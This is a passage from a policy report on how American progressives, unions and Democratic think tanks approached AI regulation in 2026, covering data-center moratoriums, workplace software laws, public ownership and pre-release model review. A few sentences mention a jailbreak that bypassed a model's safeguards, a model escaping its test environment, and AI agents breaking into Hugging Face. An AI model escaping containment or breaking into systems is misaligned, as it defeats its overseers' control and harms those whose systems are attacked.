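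The parrot view is therefore a poor reason to dismiss catastrophic misuse, since a biosecurity researcher may fear an unreliable model for the answers it sometimes gets right. It's a much better reason to worry, as a civil-rights lawyer may, about police departments and employers that trust unreliable software.

Kagan-Kans exempted politicians such as Sanders and Alex Bores, who he thought took AI more seriously than left-wing intellectuals did. In reply, Bracy agreed in *The Critics are Right* that the left could lose the politics of AI and told progressives to "get our story straight." Another writer responded with the essay *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. A New York Times column, *The left need sharper AI politics*, described left-wing talk about AI as "a collection of irritable mental gestures."

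The argument reached Netroots Nation, a large annual conference for progressives, in Philadelphia in June 2026. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) describes a workshop where about half the participants said they used AI regularly and about half said it caused more problems than it solved. When a panelist asked which tasks AI should never do, someone shouted "everything." Protesters interrupted a showcase of campaign tools with signs such as "AI don't vote." Some vendors were selling AI tools, while others saw no need for them. A few participants suggested small open-source models that campaigns could run on their own machines with renewable power. In April, organizers at Take Back Tech, a conference in Atlanta, had argued over whether to build a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley or reject the technology as irredeemable.

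A show of hands in one workshop is weak evidence about progressives in general. But the objections Jackson heard were about copyright, the environment, labor, lost skills and Silicon Valley's move to the right, and none concerned catastrophic risk. Progressives could settle all these arguments about using AI without deciding whether to support the FRONTIER Act.

### Harms groups that now back safety rules

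Some groups have moved toward supporting frontier safety legislation. Encode, which helped sponsor both of Wiener's bills, began in 2020 as a student campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms. Economic Security California Action also sponsored both bills. AI Now has kept its focus on other issues. In her Senate testimony, West (2026) asked for relief from household costs, oversight of AI companies and an end to what she called an industry bailout.

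Haven's change matters more, because at the Senate forum she had argued for putting current harms first. Writing after the midterms, she asked Congress to protect "safety *and* rights" and to act to prevent catastrophic risk, and called all of this the minimum for the new Congress. She did not endorse a particular bill. The FRONTIER Act deals with catastrophic risk, so it would meet only part of her request.

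## Unions: jobs lost, jobs built and control at work

Like the harms groups, unions are concerned with what AI is doing now, but they also have to protect their members' jobs, which vary widely. A new data center may give an electrician two years of wages and also run the software that lets a company close a call center where other union members work. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has 65 member unions with nearly 15 million workers. Its leaders can write a common platform, but member unions still take their own positions on AI.

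### Work that software might take over

The Teamsters want a human operator in every self-driving truck. This requirement would protect jobs even if the trucks drove perfectly, because a trucking company that still has to pay an operator saves little by automating. The union can also defend the requirement on safety grounds, since an operator can take over when the software fails, but that argument will weaken if the trucks improve. Axios reported that Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania backed the demand. A spokesperson for Governor Shapiro declined to say whether the governor agreed.

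Nurses worry about patients as well as jobs. In April 2026 Jamie Brown of National Nurses United accused hospital executives of using untested AI to "push unsafe staffing levels" and replace nurses' judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). If monitoring software rates a patient as stable but the nurse at the bedside thinks he is getting worse, the union wants the nurse to decide. It also wants enough nurses on the ward for one to be there.

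Performers fear being replaced by digital copies, since a studio that can generate an actor's face and voice may not need to hire the actor again. The AFL-CIO supports the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against deepfakes, and objects to companies training models on copyrighted work without consent or payment.

Many other workers already have software managing them. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler presented the federation's survey of more than 1,200 workers in a speech covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). About half said their employers used AI. Ninety-four percent thought employers should tell workers when AI is monitoring them, but only 7 percent said theirs had. Employers are probably less secretive than that gap suggests, because some of the other 93 percent may not be monitored by AI.

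Shuler also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7 percent of American workers within ten years. That is roughly 12 million people, or 1.2 million a year, which is fewer than American employers already lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. But the losses would be uneven, and a union whose members all do similar work could lose most of them while the national unemployment rate barely moved.

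Jobs can also disappear when the software doesn't work. AFSCME, which represents state and local government employees, passed a resolution in August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, stating that many officials facing budget shortfalls use AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services.

### Construction unions and data centers

AI is already a source of jobs for construction unions. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of unions with more than 3 million members, has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft to build facilities and train workers. Fortune (2026) reported that Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania was assembling a class of more than 200 apprentices after recruiting none for four years.

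Data centers accounted for only 2.3 percent of American construction spending in the spring of 2026, but they matter to the unions because members between projects are "basically on unemployment," as Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law. In return for the jobs, the unions help companies politically, for example by turning out supporters at council meetings where residents oppose a project.

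Bernie Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centers would immediately take work away from members of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers. In May 2026 the union, which has about 900,000 members, told them to lobby Congress against it. About half a dozen union leaders had stood with Sanders when he promoted the bill in April, but only the leaders of the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly supported a slowdown, and only the nurses' union formally endorsed the bill.

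Construction unions have much less reason to oppose frontier safety rules. An annual audit of OpenAI's safety plan would not stop construction, but a ban on training more powerful models might, because companies build some data centers to train them.

### The teachers' partnership with AI companies

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has nearly 2 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy planned to train 400,000 teachers over five years, which works out to less than $60 per teacher. Students were going to use chatbots whatever the union did, so there was a good case for teachers learning about them at a center their union helped run. But a union that takes a company's money may become reluctant to criticize it.

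The AFT's later conduct only partly supports that worry. Its president, Randi Weingarten, stood beside Sanders in April 2026, and the AFT signed a letter asking Congress to protect workers from AI. In May, however, she said her union did not support the moratorium, although one of its affiliates, the American Association of University Professors, had endorsed it. She told reporters she was "deferring to the AFL-CIO." The building trades' opposition is enough to explain that decision, even if the $23 million played no part.

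### The AFL-CIO convention of June 2026

In June, delegates in Minneapolis adopted the AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026), which promised a national campaign against "Big Tech billionaires" and for worker-centered AI laws in every state. The AFT belongs to the federation, so it was now part of a campaign against the industry that had paid for its academy. The resolution calls for limits on harmful uses of AI at work, transparency, copyright protection, a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs, and a role for workers in AI research and development.

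It also demands that employers bargain with unions over AI. This demand is useful for a divided federation because unions can support it without agreeing on what to bargain for. Nurses could use bargaining to keep a program off the ward, while another union might accept the same program in exchange for higher pay.

The delegates wanted union workers to build and run data centers, and owners to pay a fair share of energy costs, water costs and taxes. Under the resolution, any state tax break for an owner should come with labor standards, and the state should be able to take the money back. The delegates also asked for faster permits for power projects, as abundance liberals do, but with the kind of labor conditions that Ezra Klein complains about.

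They did not ask for a moratorium. Shuler answered "No" when Mueller asked whether she would support one, according to *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, and other union leaders at the convention also rejected the idea. Lynch argued that hospitals and universities need data centers too. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, said the resolution fell short.

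Shuler calls the choice between data-center jobs and protecting communities a false one. She is right about electricity bills, since a state can make a developer pay for its own power. Her argument is weaker for call-center workers, because the software running in a data center may replace them even if union electricians built the center to the highest standard.

Shuler was harsher about politicians. The federation invited no potential presidential candidates to the convention, and union leaders believed both parties were falling short on protecting workers, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. Shuler complained of "a dearth of leadership" among elected officials. According to the resolution, they could stand with Big Tech's pursuit of profit or with working people, "but you can't do both." Shuler expected little from Washington under Trump, so she planned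 to focus on state legislatures and on making AI an issue in the midterms and the 2028 presidential race.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

Unions had already put this choice to Newsom. In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act," which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored. Under the bill, an employer could not discipline or fire someone based solely on software that scores or ranks workers, and a human reviewer had to find other evidence for the decision. Employers also had to tell workers and job applicants that they used the software, and workers could see a year of their own data.

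Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, argued for the bill by saying "Bosses should have souls" (BenefitsPRO, 2025). In her letter urging Newsom to sign it, Gonzalez (2025) stressed that it would not ban the software. The bill passed the Senate 28 to 9 and the Assembly 45 to 17, according to the California Legislature. Scott Wiener, who wrote the state's frontier AI bills, voted for it.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, two weeks after he signed Wiener's frontier AI bill, SB 53. According to HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools." The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) had similarly complained that the bill covered employers of every size in every industry. SB 53 was probably easier to sign partly because its heavier duties fall on a handful of rich developers, while SB 7 would have put duties on a large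 share of the state's employers, including many that don't think of themselves as using AI.

The unions responded by threatening Newsom's expected presidential campaign. At a Sacramento press conference on February 4, 2026, Shuler, Gonzalez and the heads of four state labor federations, including those of Iowa, Georgia and North Carolina, told him to address AI's effects on workers if he wanted to be president (San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*). Gonzalez said her federation would sponsor or support two dozen AI bills that year.

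On May 21 Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to look for ways to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, including severance policies, subsidized employment, training and company stock. CalMatters' *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways to ease* (2026) reported that he also wanted a review of how unions were negotiating over AI. The order set up studies and did not regulate AI systems directly. Gonzalez called it welcome but insufficient, and Lynch called it "just more research." Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* reported that Gonzalez preferred Representative Ro Khanna's plan to hire a million Americans for public works and technology training.

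The California Senate had passed a new No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, two days before the order. Newsom signed it on September 30, his last day to sign or veto bills. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or fire a worker. If an employer relies "primarily" on software, a human must check the result against other information, and the employer can't use a result that this information doesn't support. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent when her personnel file shows that she was on protected leave.

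The new law, SB 947, is much narrower than the vetoed bill, SB 7. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, SB 7 would have covered independent contractors as well as employees, applied to hiring and promotion, and usually required notice before an employer used the software. SB 947 requires notice only after the decision. It also doesn't define "primarily," so an employer could claim a score was only one factor among several.

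Newsom signed a related bill, SB 951, the same day, after it too had been weakened. According to Reed Smith, the May version would have required 90 days' notice of AI-driven layoffs affecting at least 25 workers. The signed version only adds details about the automation to the 60-day notices that California already requires for layoffs of 50 or more. If an office replaced 30 of its 100 clerks with software and stayed open, the May version would have required 90 days' notice, but the final law requires none.

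Nurses got a law that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Gonzalez praised Newsom for signing what she called "first-in-the-nation bills." The threat to his campaign may have helped, but McNerney's bill had lost most of the features that Newsom complained about in 2025, so it is unclear whether pressure alone would have gotten the original signed.

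### Where union demands meet frontier safety rules

The new workplace laws, like the other state rules on automated decisions, do nothing about catastrophic risk. SB 947 applies to OpenAI and grocery chains alike, and it covers even ordinary statistical software trained with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations.

The difference also appears in the bills that unions sponsor. Sponsoring a bill takes staff time and political favors, so it is better evidence of a union's priorities than being listed as a supporter. No union sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53, while the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7 and a series of workplace bills in 2026. The clearest union endorsement of a frontier bill is still SAG-AFTRA's late support for SB 1047.

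The AFL-CIO resolution condemns "untested and potentially dangerous technologies," and a union with that view could easily support testing models before release. But the resolution's eight AI principles include no demand for such tests or for outside audits of AI developers.

Whistleblower protection is the easiest common ground. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who work on severe risks and report a danger. Delegates at the convention called for stronger whistleblower protections in general, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. A nurse who reports that hospital software misses infections and an engineer who reports that a model got out of its test environment both need assurance that their employers can't fire them for it. Unions know how to defend members who report hazards, so they could help add the whistleblower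 channel that the FRONTIER Act lacks.

Unions and safety groups both want humans to stay in control of machines. Safety groups worry that a developer will be unable to stop its own model, while unions want a person to make decisions about workers, patients and trucks, partly to protect that person's job. Someone who cared only about accidents would stop requiring a human operator if tests showed that driverless trucks crashed less often, but the Teamsters would still want one.

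Some safety groups have moved toward the unions. In 2026, forty organizations wrote to Congress asking it to put workers at the center of federal AI law and warning against a rigid national framework that would soon go out of date. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that helped lead the effort, lists the AFL-CIO, the AFT and AFSCME as signers alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, added its name in May, after the letter went to Congress. Because the letter was about workers, it is evidence that safety groups will support union demands, but not that unions will campaign for the FRONTIER Act.

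## The populist left: data centers, billionaires and public ownership

The populist left proposed the data-center moratorium that the AFL-CIO declined to support. Its leaders in Congress talk less about what a model might do than about who owns it, who pays for its electricity and who loses work to it. Bernie Sanders told an audience in May 2026 that the function of AI and robotics "is to replace human labor," according to Axios. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said AI "may make a few billionaires richer but lead to millions losing their jobs."

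Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez talks more about electricity. In the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026), she accused technology companies of "jacking up the utility costs of everyday Americans." Ro Khanna has called data centers largely "extractive." Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts fears that the public will pay again if the boom ends. In November 2025 she wrote to David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that the administration might use taxpayers' money "to prop up OpenAI," according to Common Dreams' *Ocasio-Cortez Says 'We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout' of AI Industry*.

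The complaint that data centers raise electricity bills is the easiest to check. A typical AI data center uses as much power as 100,000 households. If a utility builds a power plant and lines to serve one, and regulators spread the cost over everyone's bills, households pay for equipment they didn't need and may keep paying even if the data center closes. But regulators can instead charge the data center for everything built to serve it, and a large customer that pays more than it costs to serve would lower other people's bills. High bills are therefore a better argument for changing electricity rates than for stopping construction. Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker support a bill to make data centers cover their own energy costs.

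### The moratorium bill

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The Senate version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country, including sites already under construction. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale." It also covers any site, whatever its use, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that use a lot of power.

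The moratorium has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws that require the government to review and approve AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or take government subsidies. They would need nearby communities' consent and would have to create union jobs. The legislation would also have to explicitly end the moratorium.

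Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not come close to meeting these conditions, since it does not require companies to get approval before a release and does not address jobs or wealth. Some of the conditions may be impossible to meet. No law can ensure that AI will never displace a worker, and nearly every large building adds to carbon emissions.

The list matters less than it seems to, because any later Congress could end the moratorium with an ordinary law, whatever the first law required. The moratorium would matter mainly because companies, which can now keep building if Congress does nothing, would be unable to build until it acted. That would give the industry a reason to negotiate over safety law, but just as much reason to lobby for a one-sentence repeal.

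The two sponsors present the bill a little differently. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, describes a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" and lists "the future of humanity" among the things that unsafe products threaten. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her House office, lists "long-term economic and social stability" instead. Ocasio-Cortez refers in both releases to the "existential harm" AI poses to society, but her examples are surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and electric bills.

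### From a fringe idea to New York's pause

Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a data center moratorium, in late 2025, and most Democrats who answered questions about it at the time rejected it. That December, more than 230 organizations asked Congress for one, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill*. By June 2026, a similar letter organized by the environmental group Food & Water Watch had more than 500 signers, according to Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers*. The letter dealt mainly with energy, water and pollution. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium the same month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

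Most of Congress had not backed a moratorium. Ocasio-Cortez's bill had nine cosponsors, and *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported on July 1 that a moratorium was "not on the table" as Pallone's committee prepared to vote on data-center energy legislation.

Two weeks later New York became the first state to impose a pause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order stopping state permits for up to a year for new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts, while regulators write standards on energy, water and other effects. The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt limit. According to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026), Hochul had until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for changes.

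The order affected New York less than it would have affected Virginia or Texas. The state had not attracted the largest data centers, according to WTOP News' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), although one 500-megawatt project in Genesee County would probably have to wait. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed a moratorium that would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Hochul was willing to stop construction for a year, but she had weakened New York's frontier safety bill and would not let the state forbid the release of a dangerous model.

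By late summer, candidates in both parties were asking for pauses. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year pause, and Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio, wanted a "conditional moratorium." Khanna had declined to call for a national moratorium but now supported a pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. He had also introduced a resolution, a "Data Center Bill of Rights," which *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) treats as a rival to Ocasio-Cortez's bill.

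These candidates were not endorsing Sanders's bill, which would stop construction nationwide until Congress created a licensing system for AI. A state pause lasts about a year and ends when officials have written rules for land, water and power.

Supporters of a national moratorium have gained influence since the midterms. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor, called for its passage at a press conference on November 17. Chellie Pingree of Maine and two newly elected members joined him, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants more data centers. Other Democrats have backed a narrower measure, a ban on building data centers on public land. At least a dozen had proposed or endorsed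 one by late November, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026).

### Whether a moratorium would slow frontier AI or move it

A state pause would mostly move frontier development to other states. A company that cannot build a data center in Genesee County can build one in Ohio, and New Yorkers will still use the resulting model.

A national moratorium would probably slow frontier AI development, though not immediately. Companies would be limited to the sites they already had, but they could shift computing capacity from serving customers to training new models, and their engineers could keep finding ways to train with less computation. Much would depend on whether "upgrading," which the bill doesn't define, includes replacing old chips with better ones. If it does, American computing capacity would almost stop growing. If it doesn't,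 companies could keep adding capacity inside existing buildings for years.

Companies would also try to build abroad, so the bill would require the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country both requires government approval of AI products and shares the industry's wealth, so the ban would cover most of the world. It would make moving abroad much harder for American companies but would have less effect on China, which makes some of its own AI chips.

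Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania objects to the bill for this reason, saying "A moratorium is China First," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). Sanders wants to cooperate with China on AI safety, and his office says the export ban would stop a global race. Fetterman has the stronger argument as the bill stands, since denying chips to other countries gives China no new reason to slow down. The bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in favor of slowing AI, but both said they would do it if other countries did too, while the American moratorium would start whether or not anyone else joined.

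A moratorium also would not make any particular model safer. A company could use an existing data center to train a model that helps people make pathogens, and the moratorium would not require anyone to test it. Testing would begin only with the approval law that ends the moratorium, and Congress could pass that law without stopping construction first. The moratorium would add time, which is valuable if safety research and government expertise improve in the meantime.

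Rahm Emanuel made a similar point to Axios: "A pause is fine — but then what?" The bill's conditions are one answer, but they include no plan to build more power plants or transmission lines. A country that paused for two years without building any would have the same grid problem afterward.

Construction workers have a more immediate objection. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union said New York's pause "kills good-paying union jobs." Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez can reply that data centers built after their moratorium would have to pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices and use project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions for a whole construction site. Those terms might help an apprentice starting in 2030, but they do little for an electrician whose current project stops.

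### Taxes and a jobs program

Khanna presents Work for America, his plan to hire a million people for public works and technology training, as protection against automation, but it is small for that purpose. If AI displaces about 12 million workers over ten years, as in a Goldman Sachs estimate cited by the AFL-CIO, a million permanent jobs would offset about ten months of the losses. A laid-off accountant in Chicago may also be a poor match for a public works job in another state.

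In mid-2026, Warren proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, and Casar has his own AI tax plan. The effects of such a tax depend heavily on what it covers. A tax on profits would currently raise little from some of the best-known companies. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 but had an operating loss of $693 million, according to Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026). A tax on data centers would raise money whether or not their owners made a profit. It would also make each new site more expensive, which would slow construction somewhat without banning it.

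### The resolution against a bailout

On October 29, 2026, Casar and Maxine Waters of California, the top Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies, joined by eleven other House Democrats. The resolution opposes emergency loans, capital injections and golden parachutes for executives, and calls for helping workers, retirees and poor communities instead, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff of California planned a Senate version. In Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, Waters compared the industry's borrowing to the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

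The resolution is not binding, and Casar wants an early vote in the new Congress to put every member on record. That could influence lenders now, since banks that expect no rescue will examine loans more carefully. But promises like this are hard to keep. In September 2008 the House rejected a bank rescue, stock prices plunged, and four days later the House passed a revised version. Members who vote against an AI bailout in 2027 could face the same pressure if pension funds start losing money. The Federal Reserve can also make some emergency loans without a new vote in Congress.

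People arguing about bailouts have mostly overlooked a problem that ordinary bankruptcy raises for frontier safety. A bankrupt developer's most valuable property might be its model weights, and a court would normally try to get the highest price for them. Lawmakers who want to let an AI company fail would need a rule about who may buy a dangerous model.

### Public ownership

Sanders's most ambitious proposal, introduced in June 2026, would give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that these companies trained their models on books, songs, code and journalism that millions of people created, mostly without asking or paying them. He compares the idea to the Alaska fund that pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money.

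The comparison is imperfect because Alaska owned much of the oil, while the books and songs have individual authors. If companies took their work unfairly, the authors have the strongest claim to payment, but a check to every American would give a novelist the same amount as someone who never wrote anything. Sanders makes a stronger argument when he says a few people should not control a technology that may reshape everyone's work, because that doesn't depend on what the companies trained on.

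Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, paid in stock, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts, according to Broadband Breakfast. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, so the public would own half of Google's AI business but none of its search advertising. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his Senate office estimates that a 5 percent dividend would pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If the valuations hold, 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people. The tax would face a constitutional challenge because a court might treat it as a direct tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population.

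The fund could affect frontier safety more directly than the moratorium. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from names that Congress supplies and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares. Half the votes are enough to block a decision that needs a majority, so the commission might be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model. But it would face a conflict of interest that a regulator with no shares would not. If a six-month delay cut the value of the fund by 10 percent, everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100, and people would complain to politicians.

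Public ownership would also make it harder to keep the promise of no bailouts. Sanders has told the companies, "You won't be bailed out — period." His office adds that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell, but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. Voters who had come to rely on their dividends would want Congress to protect that income. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, also backs a public stake in large AI companies. A smaller stake than Sanders proposes would reduce this pressure but give the public less control.

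### Common ground with the populist right

Several of these ideas have supporters on the right. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said Trump favored giving Americans a stake in AI companies, although he preferred "pre-distribution" to cash payments. The administration has considered OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake. A conservative commentator in Townhall backed the resolution against bailouts and opposed government stakes, arguing that Washington would be reluctant to let a company it partly owned fail. In September 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both attended a Future of Life Institute conference on AI's dangers. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, found a real appetite there for taking on AI's owners but no clear path to legislation.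 The two sides agree most easily on what to oppose, such as a bailout or a nearby data center. Sanders's larger plans would require a federal agency to approve AI products and a public commission to help run the companies, and dislike of billionaires alone will not persuade many Republicans to vote for either.

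## Democratic-aligned think tanks and what each proposes

Bernie Sanders's moratorium bill would bar companies from building data centers until the government had a system for approving AI products before release. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants a similar check on frontier models, though it agrees with him on little else. According to Axios' *The Democratic establishment's ideas deficit*, Third Way recently declared "war" on democratic socialists and announced a $15 million campaign against the progressive left. A think tank's place on the party's left or in its center is therefore a poor guide to how strict it wants frontier rules to be.

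### The dispute over Anthropic's Fable model

In August 2026, Third Way and the Center for American Progress (CAP), one of the largest liberal think tanks, each published proposals on frontier models in response to a fight between the Trump administration and Anthropic.

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. On June 2, Trump issued an order on voluntary reviews, with a clause stating that it created no mandatory license. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, and the public lost access to both. Another company had found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards and had told officials who were not involved in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

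OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, two weeks after the Commerce Department acted. At the government's request, it first gave the model only to a small group of partners. It had to wait until July for approval to launch the model broadly.

### Third Way: a check before every release

In *Check Before Launch*, a Third Way paper, Sexton (2026) argues that the government already controls AI releases, but in an improvised way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies volunteer. It has a $15 million budget, and companies can stop cooperating at any time. Sexton thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable 5, yet OpenAI faced no comparable order. Even if officials had good reasons for the difference, customers can't tell whether a model is on sale because it is safe or because its developer is on good terms with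 the White House.

He therefore wants a law requiring someone to decide before each launch whether the model is safe to release. If it were judged unsafe, the company would have to hold it back. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure could use new models before the public did.

Sexton considers two possible reviewers and does not choose between them. CAISI could easily consult classified information, but government agencies can be slow, and a president could use the power over releases to punish a company. Licensed private verifiers, like those in Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would be more independent of the White House, but Sexton warns that verifiers paid by the companies could become "rubber stamps."

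Sexton's most useful point is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model in an emergency but doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether the public should get it. A company could apparently finish a model in March and release it in April while its verifier was still studying it, whereas Sexton's plan would delay the release.

If a company released three models a year and each review took eight weeks, it would have a finished model awaiting review for almost half the year. Sexton also gives no standard for "safe," so two honest reviewers could disagree about the same test results. He says he doesn't want to give the government a standing veto, but a CAISI that could block releases would have one. He responds that the president already has a veto in practice, and that a legal process would at least make its use more predictable.

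Either version would need a stronger CAISI, and Sexton asks for at least $100 million a year. The Trump-allied America First Policy Institute has called for the same amount.

### CAP: limits on the president

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, worries more about who controls the veto. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he argues that no single step created a licensing system, but the export controls and OpenAI's limited launch together amount to one. Congress never authorized it, and the administration has kept its framework for reviewing models secret.

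Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that nothing prevents the next decision from being corrupt. For example, officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold up one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested.

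Conner wants Congress to set requirements for frontier models and suggests that it may need to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. Any restriction, including one on an open-weight model, would come with mandatory disclosure and court review, and Congress might be able to override it.

The override would be the hardest of these safeguards to use. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive action just by voting against it. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. A restriction that expired after a month or two unless Congress renewed it would limit the president more, because he would need votes in Congress to keep it.

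Congress could combine the two proposals, since Sexton wants someone to examine every model and Conner wants rules about when officials may stop one. Neither says who should pay if a model that passed the review causes a catastrophe.

### The Progressive Policy Institute: a pause for the states

The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), founded in 1989, proposed pausing state AI regulation for three years while Congress wrote a national framework (Fung 2025, *New PPI Report Recommends Three-Year Moratorium on State-Level AI Regulation*). State legislators had introduced more than 700 AI bills in the previous year, and 26 states had adopted rules on subjects from watermarks to hiring software. Fung feared that these laws would conflict, raise companies' costs and become nearly impossible to harmonize later.

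Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Fung thought ten years was too long and opposed putting the ban in that bill.

His main evidence is privacy law, where Congress did not act early, the states passed their own laws, and those laws made a national one harder to pass. A bipartisan privacy bill did stall in 2022 partly because Nancy Pelosi and other Californians thought it would weaken their state's protections. But Congress had also failed to pass a general privacy law in the years before California passed its own in 2018. State laws can't explain that earlier failure, and pausing them would remove one reason for Congress to hurry.

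If Congress had adopted the pause in mid-2025 without an exception for frontier models, California, New York and Illinois could not have put their frontier laws into force until mid-2028, and the country would have no binding safety rules for frontier developers today. Fung wrote before Anthropic announced Mythos and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so his proposal is weak evidence of what PPI would recommend now.

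### Why some groups wrote less about frontier safety

Three of the ten new pieces that the Center for American Progress (CAP) listed on its AI page from August through October 2026 were about frontier models. Two were about companies using personal data to set individual prices, and two were about Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. The other three dealt with military AI, a Republican bill to waive federal rules for AI companies, and labor bargaining. One of the frontier pieces, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged both governments to look for ways to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

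CAP's Conner wrote that public distrust of AI, which increasingly shows up as anger at data centers, "will not be solved by frontier AI governance alone." He also asked Congress to address job losses and ban the most harmful uses. CAP's main proposal on jobs is sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry instead of one employer at a time.

In 2025 elected Democrats wanted help with jobs more than with catastrophic risk. Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* reported that the party planned to campaign on displaced workers but had not worked out the details. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had proposed that technology companies pay for a trust fund for union-led apprenticeships. PPI was more optimistic about jobs, and that June it published economist Michael Mandel's "Why AI Is Not About to Kill the Job Market."

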